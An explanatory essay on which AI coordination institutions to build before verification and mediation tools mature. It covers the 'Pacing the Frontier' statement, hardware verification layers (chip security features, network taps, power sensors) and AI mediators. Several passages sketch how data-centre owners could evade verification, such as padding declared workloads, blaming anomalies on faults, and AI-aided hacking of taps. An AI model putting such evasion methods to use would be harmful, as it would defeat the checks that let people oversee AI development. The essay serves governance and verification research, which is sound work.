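# Choosing which AI coordination institutions to build before the tools they need are ready

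## Why build institutions before the tools they need

AI coordination institutions are the laws, record-keeping rules, organisations and working relationships through which rival AI companies, or rival governments, could agree on limits to AI development and check that everyone complies. Few exist yet, and most of the tools they would rely on don't exist either. Whether to start building the institutions anyway became a public question on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and pacing it means controlling how fast it advances.

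The statement had 1,134 signatures by the end of its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employees contributed 533 signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Even so, the signers made up only about a tenth of Anthropic's staff and a far smaller share of the other companies' staff.

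*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints the full text of a letter whose only request is that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of increasingly automated AI research. According to the letter, the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and competition puts any company or country that slows down alone at a disadvantage.

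The text does not call for a slowdown now, so people who disagree about nearly everything else could sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one. The personal comments that The Decoder collected in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* differ more widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The signatures are good evidence that the signatories support preparing for a slowdown, but only weak evidence that they support slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that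 companies must slow the pace at once.

Other critics thought the statement far too mild. The signers had written that a good future "is not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, replied that experts' estimates of the chance that AI destroys civilisation run from 2% to above 90%, and that a bridge with such estimates would close the same day. He wanted the signers to ask plainly for the option to stop. At least one signer, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, shares his alarm. Thezvi quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as putting the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%, though Thomas called his numbers very approximate. Stronger wording can attract signatures. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 for an open letter that called for a prohibition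 on superintelligence, but those signers were the public at large, not the staff of the companies concerned.

Soares is probably right about the wording. For someone deciding what to build, his objection matters mostly because it affects how soon an institution needs to be ready. If the danger is both greater and nearer than the statement implies, an institution that takes five years to build loses most of its value, while one that takes five months becomes more valuable.

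### The timing problem

Suppose that in January 2028 engineers finish a device that attaches to a data centre's power supply and can reliably detect whether the chips inside are training a new AI model. An accident has just frightened two rival governments, and both want the device in every large data centre immediately. But no law lets inspectors, foreign or domestic, install equipment in a private data centre, and passing one takes a year. The device also works by comparing power readings with records of past workloads, which companies have kept in incompatible forms or thrown away. Nobody has hired inspectors, because no law had provided the money. Assembling the records and hiring inspectors takes a second year, so the device goes into use in January 2030. If the governments had started in 2026, betting that such a device would arrive, they could have used it in January 2028.

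The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites a trend in which the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, task length would grow roughly elevenfold during the device's two-year delay. The same report puts the American lead over China at about eight months, a third of that delay. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

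An institution's lead time is the time from the decision to build it until somebody can use it. Pre-building means paying for part of an institution before the tool it would use is mature. To count as mature, the tool has to work at the necessary scale, at a bearable cost, and against a party trying to cheat it, and both sides have to accept it.

### Why rivals need tools at all

A coordination tool is any technology that helps rival parties reach an agreement or check that the other side is keeping it. The device in the invented case is a verification tool, which does the checking. Another would be an AI inspector, a system that examines one party's secret data, tells the other party only whether the first party kept the rules, and then wipes its memory. None of these tools is mature, and according to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on them.

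Mediation tools are AI systems that help parties negotiate, find acceptable terms or settle disputes. Suppose two companies would each delay their next model if the other did. Neither wants to be first to name the longest delay it would accept, because doing so would reveal how far along its model is. Each could instead tell an AI system its limit in confidence. The system would propose a date that suits both, or report that there is none, and disclose nothing else.

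Such tools are needed because a party that shows restraint alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, which some invented scores can illustrate. If two companies both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so both race and each gets 2 instead of 3.

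A promise to slow down doesn't change those numbers, but a verification tool can. Suppose the tool catches a cheat with probability *p*, and when that happens the honest company goes back to racing, which leaves both with 2. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*, on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* is above one half. The tool doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to be more reliable when the reward for winning alone is larger. If that reward rises from 4 to 10, the tool must catch more than seven cheats in eight.

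The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the premise. He argued in August 2026 that the situation was so dangerous that frontier research was irrational even for a company acting alone, and that if one company stopped, the others would find it easier to stop. On his view, in the terms above, the scores for racing have dropped below the score for stopping, so companies don't need a tool to see what to do. Irving granted that this depends on how dangerous the situation really is, and that coordination would be much better than stopping alone.

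So far the companies have behaved more as the dilemma predicts. Anthropic's largest step of this kind is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, though Amodei said the wait could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. A joint 15% cap on the computing power companies devote to making models more capable, starting in January 2027, would by comparison delay an explosive acceleration by a year, according to a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They expect even a year would most likely be too short, and would use it to build something more durable.

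### Four things to build early

An advocate can start four kinds of work now. The lead times below are guesses for planning, except for the few based on events with known dates.

A legal hook is a clause or power, adopted now, that allows a tool to be used later without new legislation or a new treaty. The United States already has a small one in a 2010 statute that lets the heads of federal agencies run prize competitions. IFP proposes using it for prizes in AI verification, which the statute's drafters almost certainly did not have in mind. Adopting a new hook probably takes one to three years. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was still a bill more than a year later, even though it would require much less than access to data centres.

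Data standards are agreed formats and duties for keeping the records that a later agreement would need. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to disclose regularly how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Their sample disclosure has 64% going to making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. Agreeing on such a format might take a year, but collecting the records can't be sped up. If an agreement in 2029 needs three years of comparable accounts, someone has to be keeping them in 2026.

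Another option is a standing body, an organisation with staff and a mandate that exists before the agreement it would serve. The nearest American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and has proposed a staff of 184. IFP also points out that no organisation is responsible for making sure verification tools are ready if governments suddenly need them. Creating such a body would take perhaps two years, much of it spent recruiting people whom AI companies also want to hire.

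Trust relationships, the last kind, are working ties between the people who would have to run an agreement, formed while the stakes are still low. Their lead times vary more than those of the other kinds. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that the company had begun working with them. That took under three months with a willing host. Building such relationships between rival governments takes years, and the United States and China have only recently got as far as a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

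### Paying for the option

A family that may hold a wedding in June pays $100 in January to reserve a hall. They lose the $100 if the wedding falls through, but if it goes ahead, they have a hall when every other one in town is full. The deposit buys them option value, which is the value of being able to act later, once they know more, without having to act. It is a good buy if the wedding is fairly likely, if halls are hard to find in June, and if this hall will suit them, since a reservation for 80 seats is worth nothing to a family with 300 guests.

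That last condition is fit, the probability that what was built in advance suits the tool that arrives.

Several signers of the July statement reasoned like the family. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that the world may never use the capacity for verified coordination, but that he wanted work on it to begin immediately. Reserving a hall doesn't tempt anyone to get married, though, whereas a government with the power to slow AI development may use it too early or for the wrong ends. Joshua Achiam, another signer from OpenAI, worried about sprawling governance instruments. Two of IFP's tests for early measures address these concerns. A measure should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

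An advocate can therefore go wrong in two ways. One is to be late, as in the invented case. Governments may still act if the advocate is late. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects them to attempt some form of pacing before long, and warns that without worked-out mechanisms they will choose a flawed one. IFP fears that public pressure could lead to crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

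The other error is to pay for an institution that never fits the policy adopted. This is easy to do in 2026 because advocates of pacing AI development disagree about what to pace. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed, which requires people who can test capability. Larsen and Dean would cap a share of computing power, which requires auditors and accounts. A waiting period like Anthropic's requires logs of which model did which research. An inspectorate built for one of these approaches would be a poor starting point for the others, but a law that lets a regulator specify the records later would serve all three.

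### Who is choosing, and with what

The advocates are research institutes, funders, officials, and company staff such as the July signers. The institutes draft the designs, and the funders are mostly philanthropic at this stage. A week after the letter, US congressman Gottheimer backed the signers and called for mandatory rules in a statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

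The people choosing which institutions to build have limited money, staff time and political goodwill. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster of chips for prototyping verification tools would cost tens of millions of dollars, which a large foundation could pay, but CAISI's $84 million a year has to come from Congress. Staff time may be scarcer than money or goodwill, because in a field of 50 people, losing even one person to a year of drafting record formats would noticeably slow the work on devices.

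Goodwill is the hardest to count. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. An advocate who asked that White House for a binding inspection law would have used up a lot of goodwill for a small chance of success, while asking for a common format for audit records would have used much less. Saving all of it for a better moment is also risky, because Mowshowitz expects the employees of AI companies, whose signatures began this round of the argument, to lose their leverage over time.

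## Estimating when verification tools will be ready

A government could open a whistleblower hotline within months, but new security features inside AI chips would take years to reach most data centres. Advocates therefore need a separate date for each verification tool. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the candidates into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement without the others. The paper covers only AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and assumes a hard case in which a government and its companies collude to hide a violation.

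A verifier needs to know that a company's or country's chips did the work it declared, and that no chips did undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

### Watching the chips

Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on each other's data without either seeing the other's. Some leading AI chips already support it, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

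These features have a mixed record against attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel component that guards cryptographic keys, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. A verifier would also have to trust chips that the other side may have designed or made. Engineers can rarely repair a flaw in finished hardware, and at the prices Baker and colleagues use, replacing four million chips would cost $120 billion. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks the existing features are probably good enough to start checking commercial AI models, but wouldn't rely on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A regulator could therefore use them today to check a company's models, but two rival governments couldn't use them to check each other.

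A network tap is a device on a data cable that records what passes between chips, between servers, or between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier then checks whether the traffic matches the work the owner declared. Since the traffic contains the owner's secrets, newer designs give the verifier only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the data can recompute, but that nobody can use to recover the data. The owner stores the data, and later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching data into a sealed facility, where computers rerun the work and report only whether it followed the rules.

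A verifier needs to check only a small random sample of the records. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand, however much traffic the data centre handles.

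That calculation assumes the sealed facility can recognise a false record, but no one could rely on taps for this against a rival state today. Baker and colleagues describe the central step, confirming from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program, as an unsolved problem. Even an honest rerun may not match exactly, because AI chips add numbers in varying order and round them differently, and the discrepancies could conceal cheating. A tap between racks of servers also misses whatever passes inside a rack, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Tapping every chip would close that gap, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the fastest and most closely guarded parts of the machine.

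Analog sensors measure physical traces of computing, mainly electric power. The verifier uses these measurements to estimate the total work the chips did, then subtracts the work the owner declared. A large remainder suggests hidden work. The verifier also reruns samples of the declared work to check that it was real. An owner could cheat by padding, which means declaring a program full of useless calculations, never running them, and using the spare capacity for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest defences but consider this trick especially hard to counter. The sensors could be simple, and one per rack might be enough if the verifier accepts larger errors. Today they might help distinguish training a model from serving it to customers, but they couldn't prove that a hostile owner had followed a detailed rule.

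### Relying on people

The other three layers need no new technology. In a whistleblower programme, employees can see some of what their employer has declared and regularly meet the verifier's staff in person, so that the employer can't easily silence them. Rewards and anonymity encourage them to speak. Building a frontier model takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. A violator has to keep everyone involved quiet or confine the work to a small, loyal and closely watched group.

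Staff interviews can yield information even from people who don't intend to reveal any. Inspectors ask about a narrow, agreed set of topics and look for answers that contradict each other or the records. Practised liars may go undetected. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because they could be abused.

National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, using informants, intercepted communications and hacking. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from these agencies. But third countries can't easily check secret evidence, and a government accusing a rival may have to expose its sources to convince anyone. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking if governments strike a deal before the technical tools exist.

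Governments could use all three of these layers now, though their reliability is unknown. These layers also strengthen the hardware ones, because secretly altering a chip design or swapping a device takes accomplices, any of whom might talk. But advocates who count on whistleblowers as a stopgap should assume they will become less useful as the danger grows. IFP cites statements from the leadership of OpenAI and Anthropic that put the full automation of AI research at 2028. If that happens, far fewer people will know what a company is training, although people will still have to build and maintain the data centres.

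### The Oxford estimates

The most explicit timetable so far is in *Verification for International AI Governance*, which Harack, Trager and colleagues published in July 2025. The group, led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked which kinds of agreement governments could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
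|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

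Pacing AI development depends mostly on the fifth row, where the answer changes from no to yes. The group also gave shorter estimates for this kind of agreement. A crash programme might make a few key data centres verifiable in about one year, to a standard politicians could work with. Sturdier systems covering more of the world's computing power would probably take one to three years of intense effort. Devices outside the chips might need only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. New features inside chips would need several years, because manufacturers would have to produce the new chips and owners would have to replace the old ones.

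The group deliberately chose assumptions that make the technical problem hard, so verification becomes easier if any of them is wrong. It assumed that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a verifier can't watch only the big ones. It also assumed that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do, which makes small violations matter more. Finally, it assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work in detail.

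The estimates are pessimistic about the problem but optimistic about how hard people will work on it, which none of the four assumptions covers. The group wrote that without political will, AI computing will remain largely unverifiable. The timetable also has a technical gap. Both of the group's main schemes need a neutral data centre, secured jointly by the two sides, to run the verification programs, and the group was not sure that anyone can build one. The estimate of one to three years is best read as the time needed if nothing fundamental goes wrong.

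Baker and colleagues, writing in the same month, also thought that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large data centres. The two reports agree partly because some of the same people worked on both. Miles Brundage is an author of both, and several others wrote for one and advised on the other. Together they are therefore somewhat stronger evidence than one report, but clearly weaker than two independent ones.

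### What engineers had built by late 2026

A year later the field still had barely 50 people, by what IFP calls an optimistic count, and IFP found that most of the promising technologies had not yet become working prototypes. Expensive equipment also holds people back. One state-of-the-art AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million.

Two small companies have made the most progress in public. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that combines network taps with reruns of the recorded work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment for a government-funded team to attack. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, which describes both projects, the attackers control the test plan and publish the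 results, including failures. This makes Lucid's results unusually useful for forecasting, because developers who choose their own tests tend to choose ones they can pass.

The most informative published test so far is Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*. Amodo tried to hash all traffic on a link carrying 400 gigabits (about 50 gigabytes) a second, a common speed between racks in AI data centres. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, which Amodo considers realistic. It fell behind on very small packets, of which a full link can carry 595 million a second. A cheaper, more compact network processor failed because its built-in accelerator reached only 162 gigabits a second, as every packet had to cross the memory twice.

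The hashing works, but it needs one bulky server for every link, and a verification scheme may have to cover more than 10,000 links. Amodo concluded that some schemes will probably need purpose-built or specially programmed chips, which it has not yet tested. The requirements are also changing, because data centres began installing links that run four times as fast in 2026, and the parts for tapping those are only starting to appear.

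A second test concerned memory wipes, in which the verifier makes the owner fill a machine's whole memory with prescribed numbers before or after a job and read some of them back. This proves that nothing else is stored there. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates, from experiments on smaller machines, that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without the disks and possibly more than 24 hours with them, because the disks are slow to write. Amodo had to correct the figures it first published, which had left out part of the security requirement.

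Designs for verification devices are improving faster than the devices themselves. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues specified a gateway for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The data centre's owner and the verifier each rely only on their own processors, and optical splitters let the owner see every hash that goes to the verifier, so neither has to trust a chip the other made. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway is meant to stop the owner from getting the results of a hidden training run out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. Others would have to rerun the work, judge compliance and guard the building. Work on sensors has also reached the laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an H200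 chip.

Given these results, the Oxford group's estimate of "several months" for devices outside the chips seems plausible for a demonstration but far too short for 10,000 links controlled by a hostile owner.

### What effort can speed up, and what AI can

The Oxford group's estimates all count from the start of serious work. In April 2026, nine months after that report, its lead author still wrote that a robust system would take a few years. The expected completion date had slipped by about nine months, as one would expect if nobody had begun the intense effort. A forecast such as "2029" is therefore meaningless unless the forecaster also says how many people and how much money will go into the work.

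Advocates have some control over when verification tools will be ready, because the field has so little funding that one foundation can change its pace. Baker and colleagues counted only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the best-known family of devices outside the chips, with another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for a broader group of hardware tools. IFP suggests prizes for well-defined problems, such as working out what a data centre is doing from its power readings, and a larger contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win money for cheating without being caught. It also proposes a pilot data centre with every verification tool installed, a research programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and a consortium to coordinate the work. DARPA has done similar work before in Project Vela, which developed ways to verify the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

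AI systems should also shorten part of the work. IFP reports that in an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time achieved 23%. The unsolved steps for taps and sensors are largely problems in mathematics and software, where AI helps most. AI can write prototype code and check designs for weaknesses before anyone builds them.

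It will do much less for the physical and political steps. To keep errors small, a verifier may need one device for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions of them. Each government will want to scan the other's devices, take random samples apart and watch the factory, and will not trust its rival's AI to vouch for them. Installing equipment means sending people into guarded buildings. Hardware speed also limits some steps, such as overwriting a disk, which can take a day.

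Suppose a programme needs 18 months of research and software followed by 30 months of manufacture, vetting and installation (the numbers are invented). If AI makes the first part three times as fast, the total falls from 48 months to 36. Even if AI makes it instantaneous, the total is still 30. A better design could shorten those 30 months indirectly, as the gateway does by removing the need for jointly trusted chips. Overlapping the stages would also save time, but Baker and colleagues recommend development first, then attacks by world-class teams, then manufacture. A government that manufactures the devices before testing them this way may end up with a large stock that its rival knows how to fool.

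AI also helps people who want to cheat verification. IFP estimates that the hacking abilities of AI systems double about every five months. A tap that survives an attack in 2027 will face much stronger attackers in 2029, so passing one test doesn't show that it will stay secure.

### Turning the evidence into probabilities

The four conditions for a mature tool (scale, cost, resistance to cheating and acceptance by both sides) can be met years apart, and predicting each takes different evidence, so a forecaster should estimate a separate date for each.

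1. Write down the rule the tool will check, where it will do so, and between whom. Confidential Computing may already do for a company and its regulator, and is years away for two nuclear powers.
2. For each of the four conditions, set a test that the tool can clearly pass or fail.
3. State how much effort you assume. Then give the probability that the tool passes each test by the end of several chosen years, starting from published results.
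4. Take the latest. The tool is mature only on the day it passes its last test.
5. Repeat the exercise with a different level of effort.

In the fourth step, a forecaster who gives each condition a most likely date and picks the latest of the four will usually be too optimistic, because any of the other three may also run late. The probability that the tool has met all four conditions by a given year can't be higher than the lowest of their separate probabilities. If the conditions were independent, it would be the product of the four, which is much lower. In practice they are connected, since governments will more readily accept a tool that has survived serious attacks. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating the probabilities in sequence, starting with how likely the tool is to resist cheating, then how likely it is to work at scale if it does, and so on.

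### An example: network taps

Take an agreement between the United States and China under which ten large data centres on each side may run only declared work. Serious, well-funded development of taps begins in early 2027. The tests might be these:

- Scale: the taps hash all traffic on 10,000 links at the speed then in common use.
- Cost: they add less than 10% to the price of the hardware they monitor. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats that as the limit of what companies and governments would accept, and hopes for 1%.
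- Resistance to cheating: an expert team with a year to prepare fails to hide a large training run.
- Acceptance: both governments agree in writing to install the same design.

Amodo's results bear directly on the first test and give some reason for confidence, though the faster links are a reason for doubt. For the second test, a finished device has no price yet, but a specialised chip should cost far less than a server. The third test should get a low probability in the early years, because nobody has solved how to analyse the traffic or published an attack on a complete system.

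False alarms affect the last two tests. Cankaya points out that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a violation, but cheating becomes safer if the owner can blame every anomaly on a fault. Someone has to run the system long enough to learn its ordinary errors, and the two sides have to agree on how to investigate any other anomalies. Acceptance also depends on whether the monitoring equipment leaks secrets. The Oxford group notes that power readings taken a thousand times a second can leak data from a chip even with Confidential Computing switched on.

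All the percentages below are invented, to show the method.

| Probability that the taps pass by the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Cost | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Resistance to cheating | 15% | 50% | 70% |
| Acceptance by both sides | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| All four | 2% | 23% | 47% |

The forecaster gets the last row by answering the questions in sequence. For 2030, the chance that the taps resist cheating is 50%. If they do, the chance that they also work at scale is 80%, a little higher than in the table, because the same well-run programme would probably have solved both problems. If both conditions hold, the cost is 90% likely to be acceptable, and if all three hold, acceptance is 65% likely. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.65 gives 23%. Multiplying the four figures in the 2030 column would have given 12%.

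Acceptance is the last of the four conditions to reach a 50% chance of being met, at about the end of 2031. The complete tool doesn't reach a 50% chance of being ready until shortly after the end of 2032, and it may never be ready.

If the field stays at about 50 people, the forecaster might put the 2030 figure at 5% instead of 23%, so the extra effort adds 18 percentage points. If a domestic regulator could order American companies to install the taps, the calculation would no longer include acceptance, and the 2030 figure would rise to 36%. It might rise further, since a company acting alone is a weaker opponent than a state. Narrowing the rule also improves the odds. In the discussion under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya suggests starting with checks on how companies run finished models, because methods for verifying training are not ready.

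The forecaster should revise the table whenever someone publishes a relevant result. A specialised chip that hashes a full link in a small box would raise the figures for scale and cost. A successful attack on Lucid's racks would lower the figure for resistance, at least until engineers fixed the flaw. Paying a few hardware-security specialists from outside the field to fill in the table separately would also help, because most people now forecasting these tools are also building them.

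## Estimating when AI mediators, arbitrators and inspectors will be ready

AI systems could serve rivals as mediators, arbitrators and inspectors, and they will probably become ready for each job at a different time. A mediator makes suggestions that either party can refuse, an arbitrator makes decisions that the loser has to comply with, and an inspector checks one party's secret data on the other's behalf. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, outlined designs for all three in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026).

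### How each job would work

In mediation, each party briefs an AI delegate, which reads the background documents and asks about any priorities it can't infer. The delegates then talk to a neutral system run by a trusted third party. It receives confidential information from both sides, looks for terms both would like, and sends back a proposal. Each delegate takes the proposal to its side and explains how hard it would be to get more.

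A party can gain by lying to the mediator. Suppose company A thinks a joint delay is pointless unless it lasts at least two months, company B would accept at most eight, and the mediator proposes the midpoint, five. If B pretends its limit is four, the midpoint falls to three, which B prefers. But if A also exaggerates and demands at least five, the mediator finds no overlap and reports that no deal exists, although both would have accepted any delay from two to eight months. Forethought notes that, according to impossibility theorems, no mediator can always remove this temptation without giving up many good deals. A designer can only reduce the gain from lying or make it harder to know when lying would help.

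An AI arbitrator starts work before there is a dispute, by reading the contract and asking the parties to confirm that it has understood the terms. If a dispute arises, it collects documents and logs, interviews both sides, simulates a debate between the reasonable positions, and issues a decision with reasons. It might also release money that the parties had deposited in advance. A dissatisfied party could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or a larger one for human auditors.

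The two parties to an inspection jointly choose an AI system and the questions it will answer. The system reads the inspected party's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers and how confident it is that it saw everything and that nobody tried to mislead it. The operators then delete the data and wipe the system's memory. A human inspector can't forget what she has seen, which is why Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) listed AI arms inspectors that wouldn't leak secrets among the tools worth developing early.

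Forethought considers mediation the most achievable of the three with present technology and confidential inspection the least.

### Experiments with mediation

The best-known early experiment in AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. Each member of a small group wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system returned the statement that would win an election on those predicted rankings, then revised it after the members criticised it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reported that the 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. According to a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, the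 groups also ended up less divided, and the simulated election contributed most to the result.

That election is of little use to two rival governments, since each has a veto and there is no majority to find. The participants also risked nothing by approving a statement, because it didn't bind them.

A Stanford experiment from January 2026, *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko 2026), comes closer to a real negotiation. In it, 344 people bargained in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. In half the experiment, once a pair had struck a deal, an AI system interviewed each party privately and proposed an improved version that would take effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). The proposals did not change the price in 73 pairs and mostly added practical terms, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer.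 People who had this help rated their satisfaction at 5.6 out of 7, against 4.9 for those who didn't. Some of that gain may have come from the attention of an interviewer, since the comparison group had no interview.

The timing of the interview matters because a buyer who needs the domain by Friday will hide her deadline while the seller could still charge more. Once the price is fixed, she can safely reveal it. Two AI companies could similarly agree on the length of a delay themselves, then let an AI system suggest terms on testing, announcements and exceptions. This would work less well for them, because even after they agreed on the length, a rival could exploit the news that a company's next model is nearly finished.

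Disputes are harder to mediate than sales. In Hale and Gratch (2026), *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, people played a seller arguing over a refund for a basketball jersey with a buyer played by an AI system. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for untrained human mediators. Sellers' messages became measurably less negative after the AI mediator spoke, but not after the human mediators did. Even so, somebody walked away in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 58% with a human mediator and 54% with none. Each group had only 50 to 59 disputes, so those differences could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could also have missed a real benefit of that size.

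### Delegates that bargain

AI systems that bargain for one side have a more uneven record. In the simulated supply contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), they reached agreement 98.9% of the time, and the deals captured 95% of the available value. But they took about three rounds, where rational bargainers would need little more than one. After the experiment's penalty for delay, they kept only 66% of the value, against 96% for the rational benchmark. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that AI negotiators could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get better terms. Opening offers influenced the final deals more than the parties' priorities did.

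These failings matter less for a neutral mediator, which has to understand both sides but not outwit either. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI system that prepared people for mediation inferred their preferences with 36% less error than human mediators did in the one scenario tested.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the experiment most likely to worry a government. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, a random half of the participants had a weaker Anthropic model as their agent. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. Participants rated both models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had used both preferred the weaker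 model's results.

A government whose AI delegate is weaker than its counterpart's could lose ground in every negotiation without noticing. The gap between American and Chinese models may be smaller than the gap between one company's best model and its smallest, but Chinese officials would be right to ask how large their disadvantage was, and there is no obvious way to reassure them. A single neutral AI mediator that human negotiators from both sides brief avoids this problem, so it would be a better first product for rivals than a pair of delegates.

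### From web domains to treaties

The experiments are good evidence that AI systems can draft terms, spot trade-offs and work quickly. Several used models that were already old by late 2026, so newer models are probably better at these tasks. These skills should carry over to companies and governments, since a mediator that can find a swap between a refund and a review can look for one between testing rules and chip exports.

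The 87% acceptance rate almost certainly won't carry over to treaty negotiations. The people in the Stanford experiment bargained once, for small stakes, and answered to nobody. A treaty negotiator speaks for several ministries that disagree, and may need a legislature's consent. She has to consider how the terms will look in five years, and may have people trained in deception on her staff. No court can force the other government to comply. She would also want to know who built the mediator, which would probably be a company in one of the two countries.

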